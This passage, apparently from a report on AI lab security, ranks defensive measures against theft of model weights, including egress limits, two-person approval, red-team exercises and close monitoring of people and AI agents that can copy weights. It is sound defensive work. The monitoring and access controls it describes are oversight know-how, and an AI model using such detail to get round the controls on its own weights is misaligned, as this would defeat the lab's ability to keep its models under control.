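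Governments have also failed to protect their own secrets. Jeffrey gave the example of the American F-35 fighter jet, whose plans Chinese hackers stole by starting with less secure contractors. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including forms on which applicants for security clearances listed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. If a government vetted AI researchers in the same way, a foreign agency that stole the records would know whom to approach and how to pressure them.

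### Spending priorities for a lab near SL3

The ranking below is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much each control reduces weight theft. It applies to a lab that already requires security keys and has no route much easier than the others. If tests reveal such a route, the lab should close it first.

1. **Find every copy of the weights and delete those nobody needs.** A thief who finds a forgotten copy can avoid every other control, and searching for copies is cheap compared with building new systems.
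2. **Limit outgoing data wherever the weights are stored, and add alarms.** Anyone stealing the weights over a network has to get past this limit, including a hacker with a zero-day and an employee who has taken a bribe. Hardware should enforce it where possible.
3. **Move researchers to restricted interfaces and let no more than 20 people make copies.** Most stolen logins and most recruited employees would then be useless to a thief. This comes after data limits because rebuilding research tools takes longer.
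4. **Require two people to approve every copy and every change to the code that guards the weights.** Anthropic already has such a system for access to weights, so the main work at a similar lab is to remove overrides and keep approvers attentive.
5. **Pay an outside team to try to steal the weights by every route.** RAND recommends giving the team employee logins and access to the lab's code. Its results are the best available guide to where the next dollar should go.
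6. **Close the easiest remaining ways in.** The lab should patch exposed systems within hours, stop the help desk from bypassing security keys, and hold suppliers that can reach the weights to its own standards. An attacker needs only one opening, so this work can't replace the controls above.
7. **Watch closely what people and AI agents do when they can copy the weights or change permissions.** The group is small enough for the lab to investigate every alarm.
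8. **Build an isolated environment for the strongest unreleased model.** Capable states can probably defeat everything higher on the list, but isolation is expensive and slow to build. The lab should start early and expect to need government help.
9. **Train the rest of the staff.** Training helps people report suspicious calls, but it has barely reduced clicks in the best trials, and most employees should have no access that would help a thief reach the weights.
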